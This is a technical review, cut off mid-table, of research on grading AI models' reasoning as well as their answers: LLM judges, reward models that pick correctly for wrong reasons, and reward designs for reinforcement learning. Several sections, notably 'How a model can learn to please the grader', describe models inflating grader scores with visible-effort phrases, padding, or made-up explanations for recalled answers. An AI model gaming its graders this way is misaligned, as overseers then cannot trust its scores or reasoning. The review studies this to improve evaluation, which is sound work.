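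Judges are often told to solve the question themselves before comparing two responses, which may make the problem worse by giving them an answer to match. When Ye and colleagues tried this, accuracy improved by 0.7% for GPT-4-Turbo and 7% for GLM-4. They also tried prompting models to detect bias in a judgment. GPT-4-Turbo identified fallacy oversight in only 52% of cases and Claude 3.5 in 46%, compared with 90% and 100% for a bias towards long responses.

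There is stronger evidence for detailed marking schemes. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) had experts grade 435 model-written proofs of competition problems from 0 to 7. They also had six model judges grade the proofs using different materials, and compared the grades. The table shows how far each judge's average grade was above or below the experts'.

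| Judge | Problem and proof only | With a reference solution | With a marking scheme | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +0.92 | +0.48 | −0.38 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5 | +1.03 | +0.80 | −0.18 | +0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.50 | +1.29 | +0.15 | +0.63 |
| o4-mini | +1.57 | +0.95 | +0.31 | +0.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +2.58 | +2.45 | +0.42 | +0.73 |
| GPT-4o | +2.61 | +1.89 | +1.00 | +1.82 |

Without help, every judge graded too generously, and a reference solution only partly corrected this. A marking scheme, which lists the steps that earn points and the gaps that lose them, corrected it much more. Adding the reference solution to the scheme raised every judge's grades again, by 0.3 to 0.8 points. The increase left o3's average grade almost exactly in line with the experts' and made four of the other judges clearly too generous.

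Some of this agreement comes from the experts using the same grading schemes, which Gemini 2.5 Pro had written. Many of the problems ask for a proof and have no final answer, so matching answers can't explain all of the generosity. Ma and colleagues still found their best grader useful for choosing among 16 proofs per problem. It averaged repeated runs of a judge given both materials. The proofs it chose earned an average of 4.14 points out of 7, compared with 2.48 for those chosen by a simple pass-or-fail judge and 4.62 for those chosen by human experts.

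Pathak and colleagues tested a similar remedy on the physics exams. In a second round, GPT-5.5 had to go through each submission page by page and identify the evidence for every mark. The researchers also made the rules for three questions more explicit. For one of these, about a quantum search algorithm, the original rules gave one point for a correct diagram and two for a detailed mathematical description. The new rules split the three points among five specific features. Exact agreement with the examiners on that question rose from 15% to 45%.

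Across all the exams, exact agreement on question parts rose from 63% to 70%, and the excess on written explanations fell from 13.3% to 4.3% of the available marks. The three rewritten questions carried only about 3.6% of the marks, so most of the overall improvement must have come from the other changes or from variation between runs. The researchers had revised the instructions after studying disagreements on these same exams, so the gains may be smaller on new ones.

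The second round also recorded how confident GPT-5.5 was in each mark, so people could check the doubtful ones. On the national Olympiad exam, its marks differed from the official ones by an average of 6% of the available marks where it was confident and 17% where it wasn't. But in the final selection camp, 87 of the 1,724 marks it gave with high confidence and no request for review were off by more than a point.

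## Reward models that choose correctly for the wrong reasons

A reward model's own output can also get two scores. Many generative reward models read two responses to the same prompt, write a critique comparing them, and then pick the one they judge better. The critique is the reasoning, and the pick is the final answer, which counts as correct if people preferred the same response.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who writes that a presentation went terribly. Response A sympathises and gives some advice in a bulleted list. Response B mentions the amygdala and tells the user to practise more. The reward model correctly picks A, but the reason it gives is that a bulleted list is easy to scan. A chatbot trained with this reward model may learn to write more bulleted lists without becoming more sympathetic.

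### Comparing a model's reasons with people's

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, compared models' reasons with those in HelpSteer3, a public dataset in which people chose between two responses and explained their choices. (This is a different team from the Wang group that studied repeated sampling in mathematics.) Their measure, *rationale consistency*, takes four steps:

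1. GPT-5 splits the human explanations for a pair of responses into separate items, each naming a specific problem. It drops vague remarks, duplicates and points on which the annotators conflict. The test has 1,000 pairs with three to seven items each, 4.37 on average.
2. The model under test lists five reasons in order of importance, then makes its pick.
3. Another model scores from 0 to 1 how well each human item matches one of the five reasons. Each reason can match only one item, so a single broad complaint can't earn credit several times.
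4. The score for the pair is the total for the best set of matches, divided by the number of human items. Rationale consistency is the average over all pairs.

One prompt asks for advertisements for something called Tips, with a "count limit 100". People preferred response B and made four points about the two responses. A leaves out the name, uses hashtags and exceeds 100 characters, while B omits the idea of playing in advance. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, also picked B. o3 found three of the four points and scored 0.75, while o3-mini found none and scored 0. o3-mini praised B's emoji, clear labels and heading, which describes the ads as under 100 characters, but it never checked their length.

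Over the whole test, the two models were about equally accurate, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash differed in the same way. The highest rationale consistency among the 19 models was only about 0.4.

That average includes wrong picks, and a critique that identifies the decisive flaw but misses three lesser ones scores 0.25, so the figure doesn't mean that 60% of correct picks had bad reasons. The human items can also combine comments from several annotators, and the paper reports no score for one person's reasons against another's. The differences between models are easier to interpret and seem reliable. Matching with DeepSeek-R1 gave nearly identical scores, and the models ranked similarly on 207 creative-writing pairs labelled by other people (rank correlation 0.85).

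Wang and colleagues use the term "deceptive alignment" for cases where a reward model makes the correct choice for the wrong reasons. In AI safety, that term usually refers to a model that hides its aims in order to get through training, and nothing in these results suggests that the reward models were hiding anything.

Lai and colleagues measured the disagreement cases directly. Their "spurious correctness" is the share of correct picks whose critique misses the main reason in a reference critique. These are some of their results on HelpSteer3:

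| Model | Picks that were correct | Share of these with a mismatched critique |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.1% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 76.0% | 11.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 76.5% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% |
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 59.0% |

Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference critiques and also did the grading, so its own figure is probably too low.

The researchers then used the last two models in the table to train copies of a small chatbot, Qwen3-8B. Both copies' rewards rose steadily. The one trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of general ability, science, coding and following instructions, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse. Spurious correctness, unlike pick accuracy, would have predicted this. But the researchers compared only two reward models, which also differ in other ways.

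### Why two possible answers leave room for luck

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* compares how often correct answers come with sound reasoning in mathematics and in pairwise choices between responses. On MATH-500, a subset of MATH, correct answers almost always came with valid reasoning. On HelpSteer3, correct picks came with flawed critiques 26.1% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2% for a 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1, a specialised reward model. The paper attributes the difference to the number of possible answers, which is usually very large in mathematics but only two in a pairwise choice.

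The MATH-500 result may be too favourable, because Gemini 2.5 Pro checked the reasoning and answer confirmation bias may have led it to overlook some flaws. In two earlier studies, human annotators found flawed reasoning behind 14% and 19% of correct MATH answers, though mostly from weaker models.

Still, arithmetic supports the explanation. Suppose a judge makes 100 picks and gets 75 right. It always picks correctly when it has a valid critique and picks at random when it doesn't. All 25 wrong picks must then be guesses, and since a guess between two options is right half the time, about 25 of the correct picks were guesses too. The judge therefore had no valid critique for about half of all its picks and about a third of its correct ones. For such a judge with accuracy *a*, the share of correct picks made without a valid critique is about (1 − *a*)/*a*.

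This is the guessing model from the mathematics section, with a 50% chance of a lucky answer. The result changes a lot with that chance, even if accuracy stays at 75%:

| Chance of being right without valid reasoning | Judgements without valid reasoning, out of 100 | Unsupported share of correct ones |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (open-ended mathematics) | 26 | 0.7% |
| 50% (a coin flip between two responses) | 50 | 33% |
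| 60% | 63 | 50% |
| 75% | 100 | 100% |

A judge can do better than chance without a valid critique by relying on a superficial feature such as length. In *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a set of human-labelled comparisons in seven languages, people favoured the longer response 60.2% of the time. A judge using a shortcut that agreed with people 75% of the time would reach 75% accuracy even if none of its critiques were valid.

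The coin-flip formula can be compared with the measured rates, using the accuracies that *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* reports on HelpSteer3.

| Judge | Accuracy | Flawed share if unsupported picks were coin flips | Measured flawed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.1% | 22% | 26% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80.4% | 24% | 34% |
| RM-R1 (7B) | 65.0% | 54% | 44% |

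The paper also reports that wrong picks almost always came with flawed critiques. Assuming they always did, these three judges picked correctly in 54%, 58% and 45% of the cases where their critiques were flawed, which is close to chance.

The measured rates depend on how accurately Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether a critique's main arguments matched the human ones. This method agreed with the researchers' hand labels on 45 of 49 critiques. If its error rate is the same for critiques that match and critiques that don't, the correction formula from the section on scoring lowers Gemini's flawed share from 26% to about 21%.

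### Training on picks and reasons

Both teams trained reward models on the human reasons as well as the picks. Wang and colleagues multiply two rewards. The first is 1 for a correct pick and 0 for a wrong one. The second is higher when more of the model's reasons match human items and when the matching reasons come early in its list. With four human items, matches in first and third place score (1/1 + 2/3)/4, or 0.42, while matches in fourth and fifth place score (1/4 + 2/5)/4, or 0.16. A correct pick with no matching reasons gets a total reward of 0.

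Rewarding both picks and reasons, instead of picks alone, raised the accuracy of the same base model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, from 84.9% to 87.1% on RM-Bench and from 75.7% to 82.0% on JudgeBench, two tests of whether a grader picks the better response. The reasons changed much more. Rationale consistency was 0.25 before training, fell to 0.21 after training on picks alone, and rose to 0.37 after training on both. Before training, 18% of reasons praised one response without comparing it to the other. That share was 62% after training on picks alone and 0.05% after training on both.

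Rationale consistency, which measures agreement with human reasons, improved much less on creative writing, from 0.24 to 0.25. Training only on final choices lowered it to 0.17.

Lai and colleagues found that training on picks alone doesn't always make the reasons worse. On HelpSteer3, it raised spurious correctness from 40.0% to 46.9% for a 14-billion-parameter model but lowered it slightly, from 45.8% to 44.6%, for an 8-billion-parameter one. Rewarding a correct pick only when its critique matched the reference lowered spurious correctness to 29.2% for the larger model and 34.6% for the smaller one.

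Wang and colleagues also used their reward models to train a chatbot, then tested it on Arena Hard v2, where a model judge compares chatbots' responses. The chatbot scored 41.1% on creative writing before this training, 62.0% after training with the reward model trained on picks alone, and 69.1% after training with the one trained on both. On hard prompts, the two trained versions scored 19.1% and 21.2%, a difference that could be due to chance.

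The method in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* is more lenient. A correct pick always earns 1 point, plus a bonus if the critique's main arguments overlap enough with the human ones. A wrong pick earns no bonus, however good its critique. The overlap score also penalises extra arguments, because the model learned to list far too many when the researchers rewarded only the share of human arguments covered.

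Human explanations are expensive, and only about 36,000 of the 164,000 training pairs had them. The researchers therefore trained another model, MetaRM, to predict the reward on those pairs, then used its predictions to set the bonus for the rest. They kept updating MetaRM during training, because a fixed version became less accurate as the reward model's critiques changed.

Adding the bonus raised a 7-billion-parameter reward model's average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper's table gives 64.8%, but that isn't the average of the seven scores listed.) The benefit was clearer when the reward model had to choose the best of eight programs. The chosen program passed its tests 86.0% of the time, compared with 75.0% for a reward model trained on picks alone and 77.1% with no selection. Running a program gives an objective result, so a judge's taste can't explain this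 improvement.

The researchers also trained two chatbots, one with each reward model, and had four model judges compare their responses. On average, the judges preferred the chatbot trained with the new reward model in 52.3% of comparisons and the other in 39.4%. The preferred chatbot's responses were shorter, so the judges weren't simply rewarding length.

### When a different reason is also good

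All these scores use the human reasons as an answer key, but the reasons are incomplete. In one HelpSteer3 conversation, a user claims that "Geoffrey Hurd" admitted to being hypnotised by Margaret Thatcher. An annotator pointed out that Hurd's first name was Douglas. GPT-5 left this remark off the list of items as extraneous, so a model that criticises a response for missing the mix-up gets no credit. The list for the Tips advertisements also depends on a debatable reading of the prompt. Response A's advertisements total about 65 words, so the response breaks the "count limit 100" only if the limit is in characters.

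Mikhailov and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their data, where one person labelled each comparison and a second checked it. The same preference can have many good justifications, and the reasons people give can omit some of them.

A reward model can also pick wrongly for a good reason. In the *R-Align* results, GPT-5 picked wrongly on 24% of pairs. If those picks had been random guesses, about as many other guesses should have been correct by luck, but GPT-5 made correct picks with mismatched critiques on only 9% of pairs. Most of its wrong picks therefore weren't random. GPT-5 presumably preferred the other response for consistent reasons, and some of those reasons may have been as good as the annotators'.

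A critique can clearly support a choice that people reject, so checking only that it supports the judge's pick doesn't solve the problem. Mikhailov and colleagues showed people critiques without the prompt or the responses and asked which response each critique favoured. When the judge had picked wrongly, people could still identify its pick from 87% of the critiques.

In *Judging the Justification*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) grade critiques without using human reasons. Their method, DeCert, checks whether the responses support the critique's claims, whether the critique covers the important differences between the responses, and whether its verified claims are enough to justify its pick. They then train the reward model partly on pairs of critiques that reach the same correct pick, one better argued than the other. With Qwen3-8B, this gave 76.2% accuracy on RM-Bench, compared with 73.5%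 from training on picks alone. Although the training used no human reasons, the model's match with them also rose, from 0.21 before training to 0.26.

DeCert's grades come from language models, and this task is hard for them. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 36 of the 49 hand-labelled critiques correctly without seeing the human reasons, and 45 when it could compare the critiques with those reasons.

Sun and colleagues also tested whether critiques respond to evidence. They edited one response in each of 1,000 pairs to change an important issue, then checked whether the critique's assessment of that issue changed too. DeCert raised the share of critiques whose assessment changed from 64.5% to 88.9% for a Llama model and from 87.2% to 93.4% for Qwen3-8B. The researchers acknowledge that these results don't show that the critique faithfully describes how the model made its decision.

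## Training on the answer, the reasoning or both

The flaws a grader misses matter more once developers use its scores to train a model. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several responses to each question, a grader gives each response a number called a *reward*, and training makes the highly rewarded responses more likely. In *answer-only reinforcement learning*, the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the circumference response from the first section would get the same reward as a proper derivation. Developers can also reward the reasoning, alone or together with the answer.

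### DeepMind's comparison in 2022

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first thorough comparison of training on the reasoning and training on the final answer, using a 70-billion-parameter model and the grade-school problems in GSM8K. One version learned to imitate human-written solutions, so its training supervised every step. Another started with five worked examples in its prompt. In each of five rounds, it wrote 96 solutions to each training problem, and the researchers fine-tuned it on those with the correct final answer.

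At test time, each model generated 96 solutions per problem, and a majority vote or a reward model picked one. For each model, raters then marked the steps of 200 solutions that had correct answers.

| Training | How the solution was picked | Wrong answers | Correct answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
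| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions, then final answers | Outcome reward model | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| Outcome reward model's scores | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Human solutions, then process reward model's scores | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Training on final answers gave nearly the same rate of wrong answers as training on human solutions, but much worse reasoning. In one solution, the model correctly worked out that a man uses 12 face masks every 2 days, but wrote that "there are 2 days in a day".

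Uesato and colleagues report a reasoning error of 12.4% at best for models trained directly on final answers and 3.8% for their best process-based method. However, the 12.4% applies only to models that never trained on human solutions. The model trained first on human solutions and then on final answers had a reasoning error of 3.7%. The raters also disagreed a lot. Counting only errors that both raters marked lowers the 12.4% to 2.1% and the 3.8% to 0.5%, or about four solutions compared with one.

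The experiment also tested outcome reward models, which learn only whether the final answer was correct. Surprisingly, on 913 steps that people had labelled, the outcome reward model's predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time and the answer labels only 77% of the time. Part of the reason may be that a sound early step is labelled "wrong" if the solution later fails, which a model can't predict. But the researchers found a similar pattern in final steps alone. They suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for the model than working out the answer internally.

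This would explain why training on the outcome reward model's scores, instead of directly on final answers, cut the reasoning error from 12.4% to 5.5%. Uesato and colleagues warn that the same may not hold in other fields, where wrong steps may lead to the right answer more often than they do in mathematics. Wrong steps seldom lead to the right answer in grade-school problems, but they do so much more often in olympiad problems and multiple-choice questions, where a reward model trained on answers would learn to accept more flawed reasoning.

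### The dispute over answer-only training

Recent papers disagree on whether answer-only reinforcement learning improves reasoning. In *Prioritizing the Best*, Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on questions about pictures and diagrams. (This is a different team from the Jia group behind LCA.) A model judge then checked whether the reasoning trace in each response supported the stated answer. In one failure, the trace derived −11 but the model answered 10.

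Training on the answer alone raised accuracy on five benchmarks from 49.0% to 53.6%. But the share of responses with both a correct answer and a reasoning trace that supported it barely changed, from 47.3% to 47.4%. The share of correct answers that the trace didn't support therefore rose from about 3% to 12%.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) came to a more favourable conclusion in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version given answer-only training on 17,000 mathematics problems. Under pass@K, which needs only one correct answer in K attempts, the original model catches up with the trained one as K grows, but Wen and colleagues argue that many of its successes at large K are guesses. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, requires at least one attempt in which both the answer and the reasoning trace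 are correct. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on this measure even with 1,024 attempts per question. The gap was smaller on MATH-500 and the AMC, which the original model could already solve with enough attempts, and there was no gap on a benchmark with many physics questions.

Wen and colleagues also prove a theorem about why this could happen. Training of this kind usually compares each reward with the average for the same question. Suppose a model writes 100 responses to a question. Forty have sound reasoning and a correct answer, 15 have flawed reasoning and a correct answer, and 45 have flawed reasoning and a wrong answer. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.55, so each correct response scores 0.45 above average and each wrong one 0.55 below. The responses with sound reasoning therefore average +0.45, and those with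 flawed reasoning average (15 × 0.45 − 45 × 0.55)/60, or −0.30. Training favours sound reasoning overall, as long as sound reasoning reaches the correct answer more often than flawed reasoning.

However, the 15 lucky responses also score +0.45 each. If training replaced the 45 wrong responses with correct ones in the same ratio of sound to lucky, 73 responses would be sound and 27 would be lucky. Sound reasoning would be much more common, but 27% of correct answers would still come from flawed reasoning.

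Something similar seems to happen in practice. Wen and colleagues repeated the training and found that the share of correct answers with sound reasoning rose. But after 400 steps, when the model answered most training questions correctly on nearly every attempt, the median share was still only about 70%. At that point every response to a question gets the same reward, so answer-only training cannot improve the reasoning further.

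The two papers measure different things. Jia and colleagues check whether the trace leads to the stated answer, so a trace full of errors can pass, as the circumference response would. Wen and colleagues' judge is supposed to reject any trace with a serious error. The traces in Jia and colleagues' study could therefore have become more accurate without changing the 47% figure.

The training data seem to matter more. Most of the questions Jia and colleagues used for testing were multiple-choice, and a model can reason towards one option and then pick another. When they trained the same model on GSM8K, which has only text, and tested it on the same image benchmarks, supported accuracy rose from 47.2% to 50.7% and the unsupported share of correct answers fell. This agrees with Wen and colleagues' findings. The result of image training also varied, both during training and between runs. In the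 main experiment, supported accuracy rose to about 51% within 30 steps, then fell to 47.4% at step 140, and another run on the same image data ended at 49.9%.

Answer-only training can therefore improve reasoning on text-based mathematics and still fail to improve it on image questions. The results conflict only if they are read as claims about answer-only training in general. Applying both measures to the same models would show how much of the difference comes from the measures, but nobody has done this yet.

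Rewarding only the answer may worsen a model's explanations when it has already seen the answers to its training questions. In *To Reason or to Fabricate*, Lin, Zhang and Feng (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on about 5,000 medical exam questions, mostly without explanations, and then ran answer-only reinforcement learning on the same questions. Accuracy on that exam rose from 49.5% to 61.2%. But when a judge compared explanations for correct answers on the training questions, it tended to prefer those written before the reinforcement learning. A model can earn the full reward by recalling an answer and then making up an explanation. The researchers created this overlap deliberately, so the effect is probably weaker in ordinary training, where a model remembers only some of the answers.

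### Formulas for combining the scores

Let *A* be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let *R* be a reasoning score between 0 and 1. Researchers have combined them in three main ways:

- **Weighted sum:** λ*R* + (1 − λ)*A*, where λ is the weight on reasoning
- **Gate:** *A* × *R*, so a response needs both to earn anything
- **Ranking:** 1 for each correct answer, plus or minus an adjustment for how its reasoning compares with that of the other correct responses

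Jia and colleagues have a judge rank the correct responses to a question, with ties allowed. A response gets one point for each response ranked below it and half a point for each tie, and its score is the total divided by the number of other correct responses. The adjustment is this score minus the group's average. If response A beats B and C, which tie, and all three beat D, the scores are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the rewards are 1.5, 1, 1 and 0.5. Wrong answers get a reward of 0.

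The table shows the reward for each of the four outcomes, with *R* = 1 for sound reasoning and 0 for flawed reasoning. The ranking row assumes that the correct responses include one with sound reasoning and one with flawed reasoning.

| Reward | Correct, sound | Correct, flawed | Wrong, sound | Wrong, flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reasoning only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
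| Weighted sum, λ = 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Weighted sum, λ = 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Gate | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ranking | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| StructReward | 1.2125 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

In a weighted sum, λ determines which disagreement case training favours. When λ is above 0.5, sound reasoning with a wrong answer gets a higher reward than a lucky correct answer. A gate gives both nothing, which is harsh when the model's answer was right but the checker failed to recognise it. With ranking, a lucky response still gets the full 1 point if it is the only correct one, because there are no other correct responses to rank it against. Unlike answer-only rewards, all three methods can still give responses different rewards when every answer is correct.

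StructReward, from Li, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *StructReward*, is a partial gate:

reward = 0.10*F* + 0.25*A* + 0.75 × *A* × *R* × (1 + 0.15*C*)

*F* is 1 if the response follows the required format, and *C* is 1 if the last step's result matches the stated answer. *R* is the share of the response's steps whose results match those of a reference solution, in order. For a well-formatted response:

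- A correct answer with every step matched and a consistent last step earns 0.10 + 0.25 + 0.75 × 1.15 = 1.2125.
- A correct answer with no step matched earns 0.10 + 0.25 = 0.35.
- A wrong answer earns 0.10, even if every step matches, because *A* = 0 cancels everything except the format credit.

The matching rules compare only the results of steps, not the text around them. Suppose the reference solution to the circle problem has two steps, with results πr² and 4π. A response that used the circumference formula, with results 2πr and 4π, would match one of the two steps and earn 0.78. If it put everything in one step with the result 4π, it would earn the full 1.2125. As with other reference steps, a sound solution that used a different method could earn much less. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the reward as measuring agreement with a reference, not validity.

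The full training method raised average accuracy by about 4 points for each of three Qwen models. But it combined the step reward with fine-tuning on worked solutions and exercises in spotting errors, and no version was tested without the step reward, so the results can't show whether rewarding the steps helped.

### What happens when training rewards the reasoning

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) provide a cleaner comparison in *PRIME*. This is a third Wang group, and PRIME is a different dataset from PRIMEAPE. They first built a benchmark for graders from 2,530 responses to university-level science, mathematics and engineering questions. Eighteen experts labelled each response for whether the answer was correct and whether the derivation was sound. To make the benchmark hard, they kept only responses on which a model judge gave conflicting verdicts when asked eight times.

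They then trained two models with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. One model was rewarded when the grader accepted its answer, and the other only when the grader accepted both the answer and the derivation.

| Model and reward | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | SuperGPQA | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, answer only | 21.0% | 18.7% | 26.9% | 37.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, gate | 29.6% | 22.4% | 31.0% | 41.7% |
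| Qwen3-14B, answer only | 28.9% | 21.6% | 41.3% | 43.2% |
| Qwen3-14B, gate | 37.1% | 30.7% | 31.6% | 47.1% |

The gate improved every result except the larger model's score on SuperGPQA, a broad test of graduate-level knowledge, which fell by almost 10 points. A gate with a weaker grader, GPT-OSS-20B, left that score at 40.4%, so checking derivations doesn't always cause such a drop. These results show that rewarding sound reasoning can improve answers too. But all seven tests grade only answers, so they don't measure how often the trained models reach correct answers through flawed reasoning.

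Wang and colleagues also trained both models with four other graders. A grader's accuracy on PRIME closely predicted how well the trained model did, explaining 94% of the variation for the smaller model and 92% for the larger one. The graders' accuracy on answers alone explained only 55% and 44%. The ability to judge derivations therefore seems to matter most, although five graders are too few to be sure.

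GPT-OSS-120B, the best of the five, caught only 46% of the correct answers with flawed derivations in PRIME. In training, it would therefore still reward more than half of the responses that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, if they were as hard to judge as these. CompassVerifier, a model built for checking answers, caught 5%. Training apparently benefits from a grader that catches some flawed reasoning, even if it misses most of it.

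Mang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B twice, once with rewards for correct answers and once with rubric scores as rewards. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a marking rubric for each problem, and a small reward model learned to score solutions against it from 0 to 10. With 1,024 attempts per question on the 2024 AIME, the answer-trained model produced at least one correct answer with sound reasoning on 26.7% of questions, and the rubric-trained model did so on 62.6%. When correct answers counted regardless of reasoning, the figures were about 58% and 84%.

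The types of error also changed. Unjustified jumps to the answer fell from 175 to 50, and steps that ignored a necessary condition fell from 232 to 113. Errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118. Mang and colleagues attribute the increase to longer solutions, which have more steps where a mistake can occur.

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rubrics, scored the reward model's training examples and judged the final results, so flaws it consistently misses could have inflated the improvement. The team compared Gemini's verdicts with human labels and found good agreement (an F1 score of 0.90) and no bias towards the rubric-trained model. The reward model was less accurate, and 17.6% of the solutions it gave full marks had flawed reasoning.

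Xie and colleagues reward individual steps. They first had a judge check 1,000 solutions by Qwen3-8B to problems from a training set. Half of the 388 solutions with correct answers had at least one wrong step. Overall, 18% of the steps in those solutions were wrong, while 50% of the steps in solutions with wrong answers were right. A single reward for the whole response treats all of its steps alike, so it encourages wrong steps when the answer is correct and discourages right steps when the answer is wrong.

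Their method applies each rubric item's reward only to the step that the judge named for it. To compare this with a rubric reward for the whole response, they had another judge check one response per problem on the 2025 AIME.

| Training | Correct, sound | Correct, flawed | Wrong, sound | Wrong, flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0 | 4 | 22 |
| Rubric reward for the whole response | 10 | 2 | 4 | 13 |
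| Rubric rewards for each step | 14 | 0 | 3 | 13 |

With only 29 or 30 responses per row, the difference between the two rubric methods could easily be due to chance. The wrong answers with apparently sound reasoning are also suspicious, since stricter studies find almost no such cases in mathematics. The judge may have missed an error in the reasoning, or the model may have run out of space before it could answer.

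Rewarding the reasoning doesn't always help. In Jia and colleagues' experiment, adding a process reward model's scores gave a supported accuracy of 46.8%, slightly below that of answer-only training, and lowered overall accuracy from 53.6% to 49.1%. Separate scores from a model judge gave a supported accuracy of 52.3%, and the judge's rankings gave 54.7%. The ranking rewards were also more stable than the separate scores when the researchers graded the same responses four times.

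Lin and colleagues also got worse results when they added a process-based reward. Average accuracy on six medical and biology tests was 47.8%, compared with 53.0% for answer-only training. Their own method reached 55.4%. It first shows the model the correct answer and has it write explanations. It then rewards an ordinary response only if the answer is correct and a judge usually prefers the response's reasoning to those explanations.

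*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) tested different weightings of the reasoning and answer scores on GSM8K with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model. The reasoning score was the share of steps that matched the calculations in a reference solution, with a penalty for far too many steps.

| Weight on reasoning (λ) | Correct answers | Valid traces |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (reasoning only) | 63.7% | 22% |
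| 0.9 | 61.1% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 57.4% | Not reported |
| 0.1 | 49.3% | Not reported |
| 0 (answer only) | 53.8% | 40% |

Rewarding only the reasoning gave the most correct answers, probably because a small model rarely gets a whole problem right at first and learns more from credit for single steps. But it also gave the fewest valid traces (22%), which contradicts the abstract's claim that these traces had "higher step validity". The validity figures come from only 45 questions and one training run per version, so the difference between 22% and 40% could be chance. The difference between 22% and 60% is less likely to be chance, and suggests that a small reward for the final answer kept the reasoning coherent.

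### How a model can learn to please the grader

Suppose a judge tends to pass flawed solutions that end with a paragraph of checking. A few of the model's responses happen to end that way, so they score higher and training makes them more common. Eventually nearly every response ends with a paragraph of checking, and the judge's scores have risen even though the reasoning is no better.

Best-of-N selection can exploit the same weakness in the grader only to the extent that the model already writes responses that trigger it, whereas training changes what the model writes. Training may also move the model away from the kind of responses the grader was tested on, so that an error rate measured beforehand no longer applies. Jia and colleagues suggest that this is why their process reward model helped only early in training. Mang and colleagues list a related limitation of their fixed reward model,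 which may score sound reasoning too low when it is of a kind the reward model was not trained on.

Requiring a correct answer as well limits the damage, because a persuasive argument for a wrong answer earns no reward. But a model can still recall or guess the answer and write a plausible derivation for it. The grader has to catch these responses, which are the ones that process reward models and model judges most often miss.

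Xie and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B used an average of 0.9 self-correction phrases per response on the 2025 AIME before training, and 25.4 after training with the rubric reward for whole responses. Responses with persistent repetition or self-correction were right 24% of the time, compared with 53% for the others. They conclude that the model had learned to inflate its rubric score with visible effort.

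That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. By their broader definition of looping, which includes repeated headings and paragraphs, the untrained model looped more often (57% of responses) than the trained one (48%). Harder problems may also cause both more self-correction and more wrong answers. And the comparison leaves out a model trained only on answers, which might have developed the same habit, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from the rubric.

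To stop a high rubric score from distorting the comparison of answers, they calculate the answer reward and the rubric rewards separately, each relative to other responses to the same question, before adding them. This separation and the step-by-step rewards together reduced self-correction phrases to 14.8 per response and looping to 26.5%. Most of the improvement in accuracy came from rewarding individual steps, since merging the two rewards again lowered average accuracy only from 72.5% to 72.1%. Without the comparison between responses at each step, training collapsed, and the model put its whole solution into a single step.

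The small-model experiment fits the same pattern, but it isn't clear evidence that the model learned to please the grader. The model that Palandye and colleagues trained only on reasoning wrote the longest solutions despite the length penalty, sometimes repeating steps, and GPT-4o often found contradictions in them. However, on the same 45 questions, only 64% of its steps earned the reasoning reward, compared with 77% for the model trained on answers alone. If it had learned to exploit that reward, its share should have been higher.

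Mang and colleagues' rubric-trained model also wrote longer solutions. They argue that the extra length wasn't padding to get a higher score from the reward model, because longer responses were less likely to be correct and sound (a correlation of −0.24). But hard problems produce both longer responses and more failures, so this correlation doesn't rule out padding. The human check of the final judge is better evidence because it found no bias towards the rubric-trained model's responses.

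A model that never trained against a reasoning grader could also get better at passing one. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their results could also mean that answer-only training taught the model to write traces in which the judge can't find any error. To test the judge, they read traces it had rejected and agreed with the rejections. Reading a sample of accepted traces from before and after training would test this alternative explanation.

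## Reporting and acting on a disagreement

Reports of evaluations that grade both answers and reasoning should include the full two-by-two table of answer and reasoning scores, the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning (and its confidence interval), and the grader's error rates. Readers can then count the disagreements and judge how far to trust the count.

### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 250 questions and people check every reasoning trace.

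| | Sound reasoning | Flawed reasoning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 180 | 20 | 200 |
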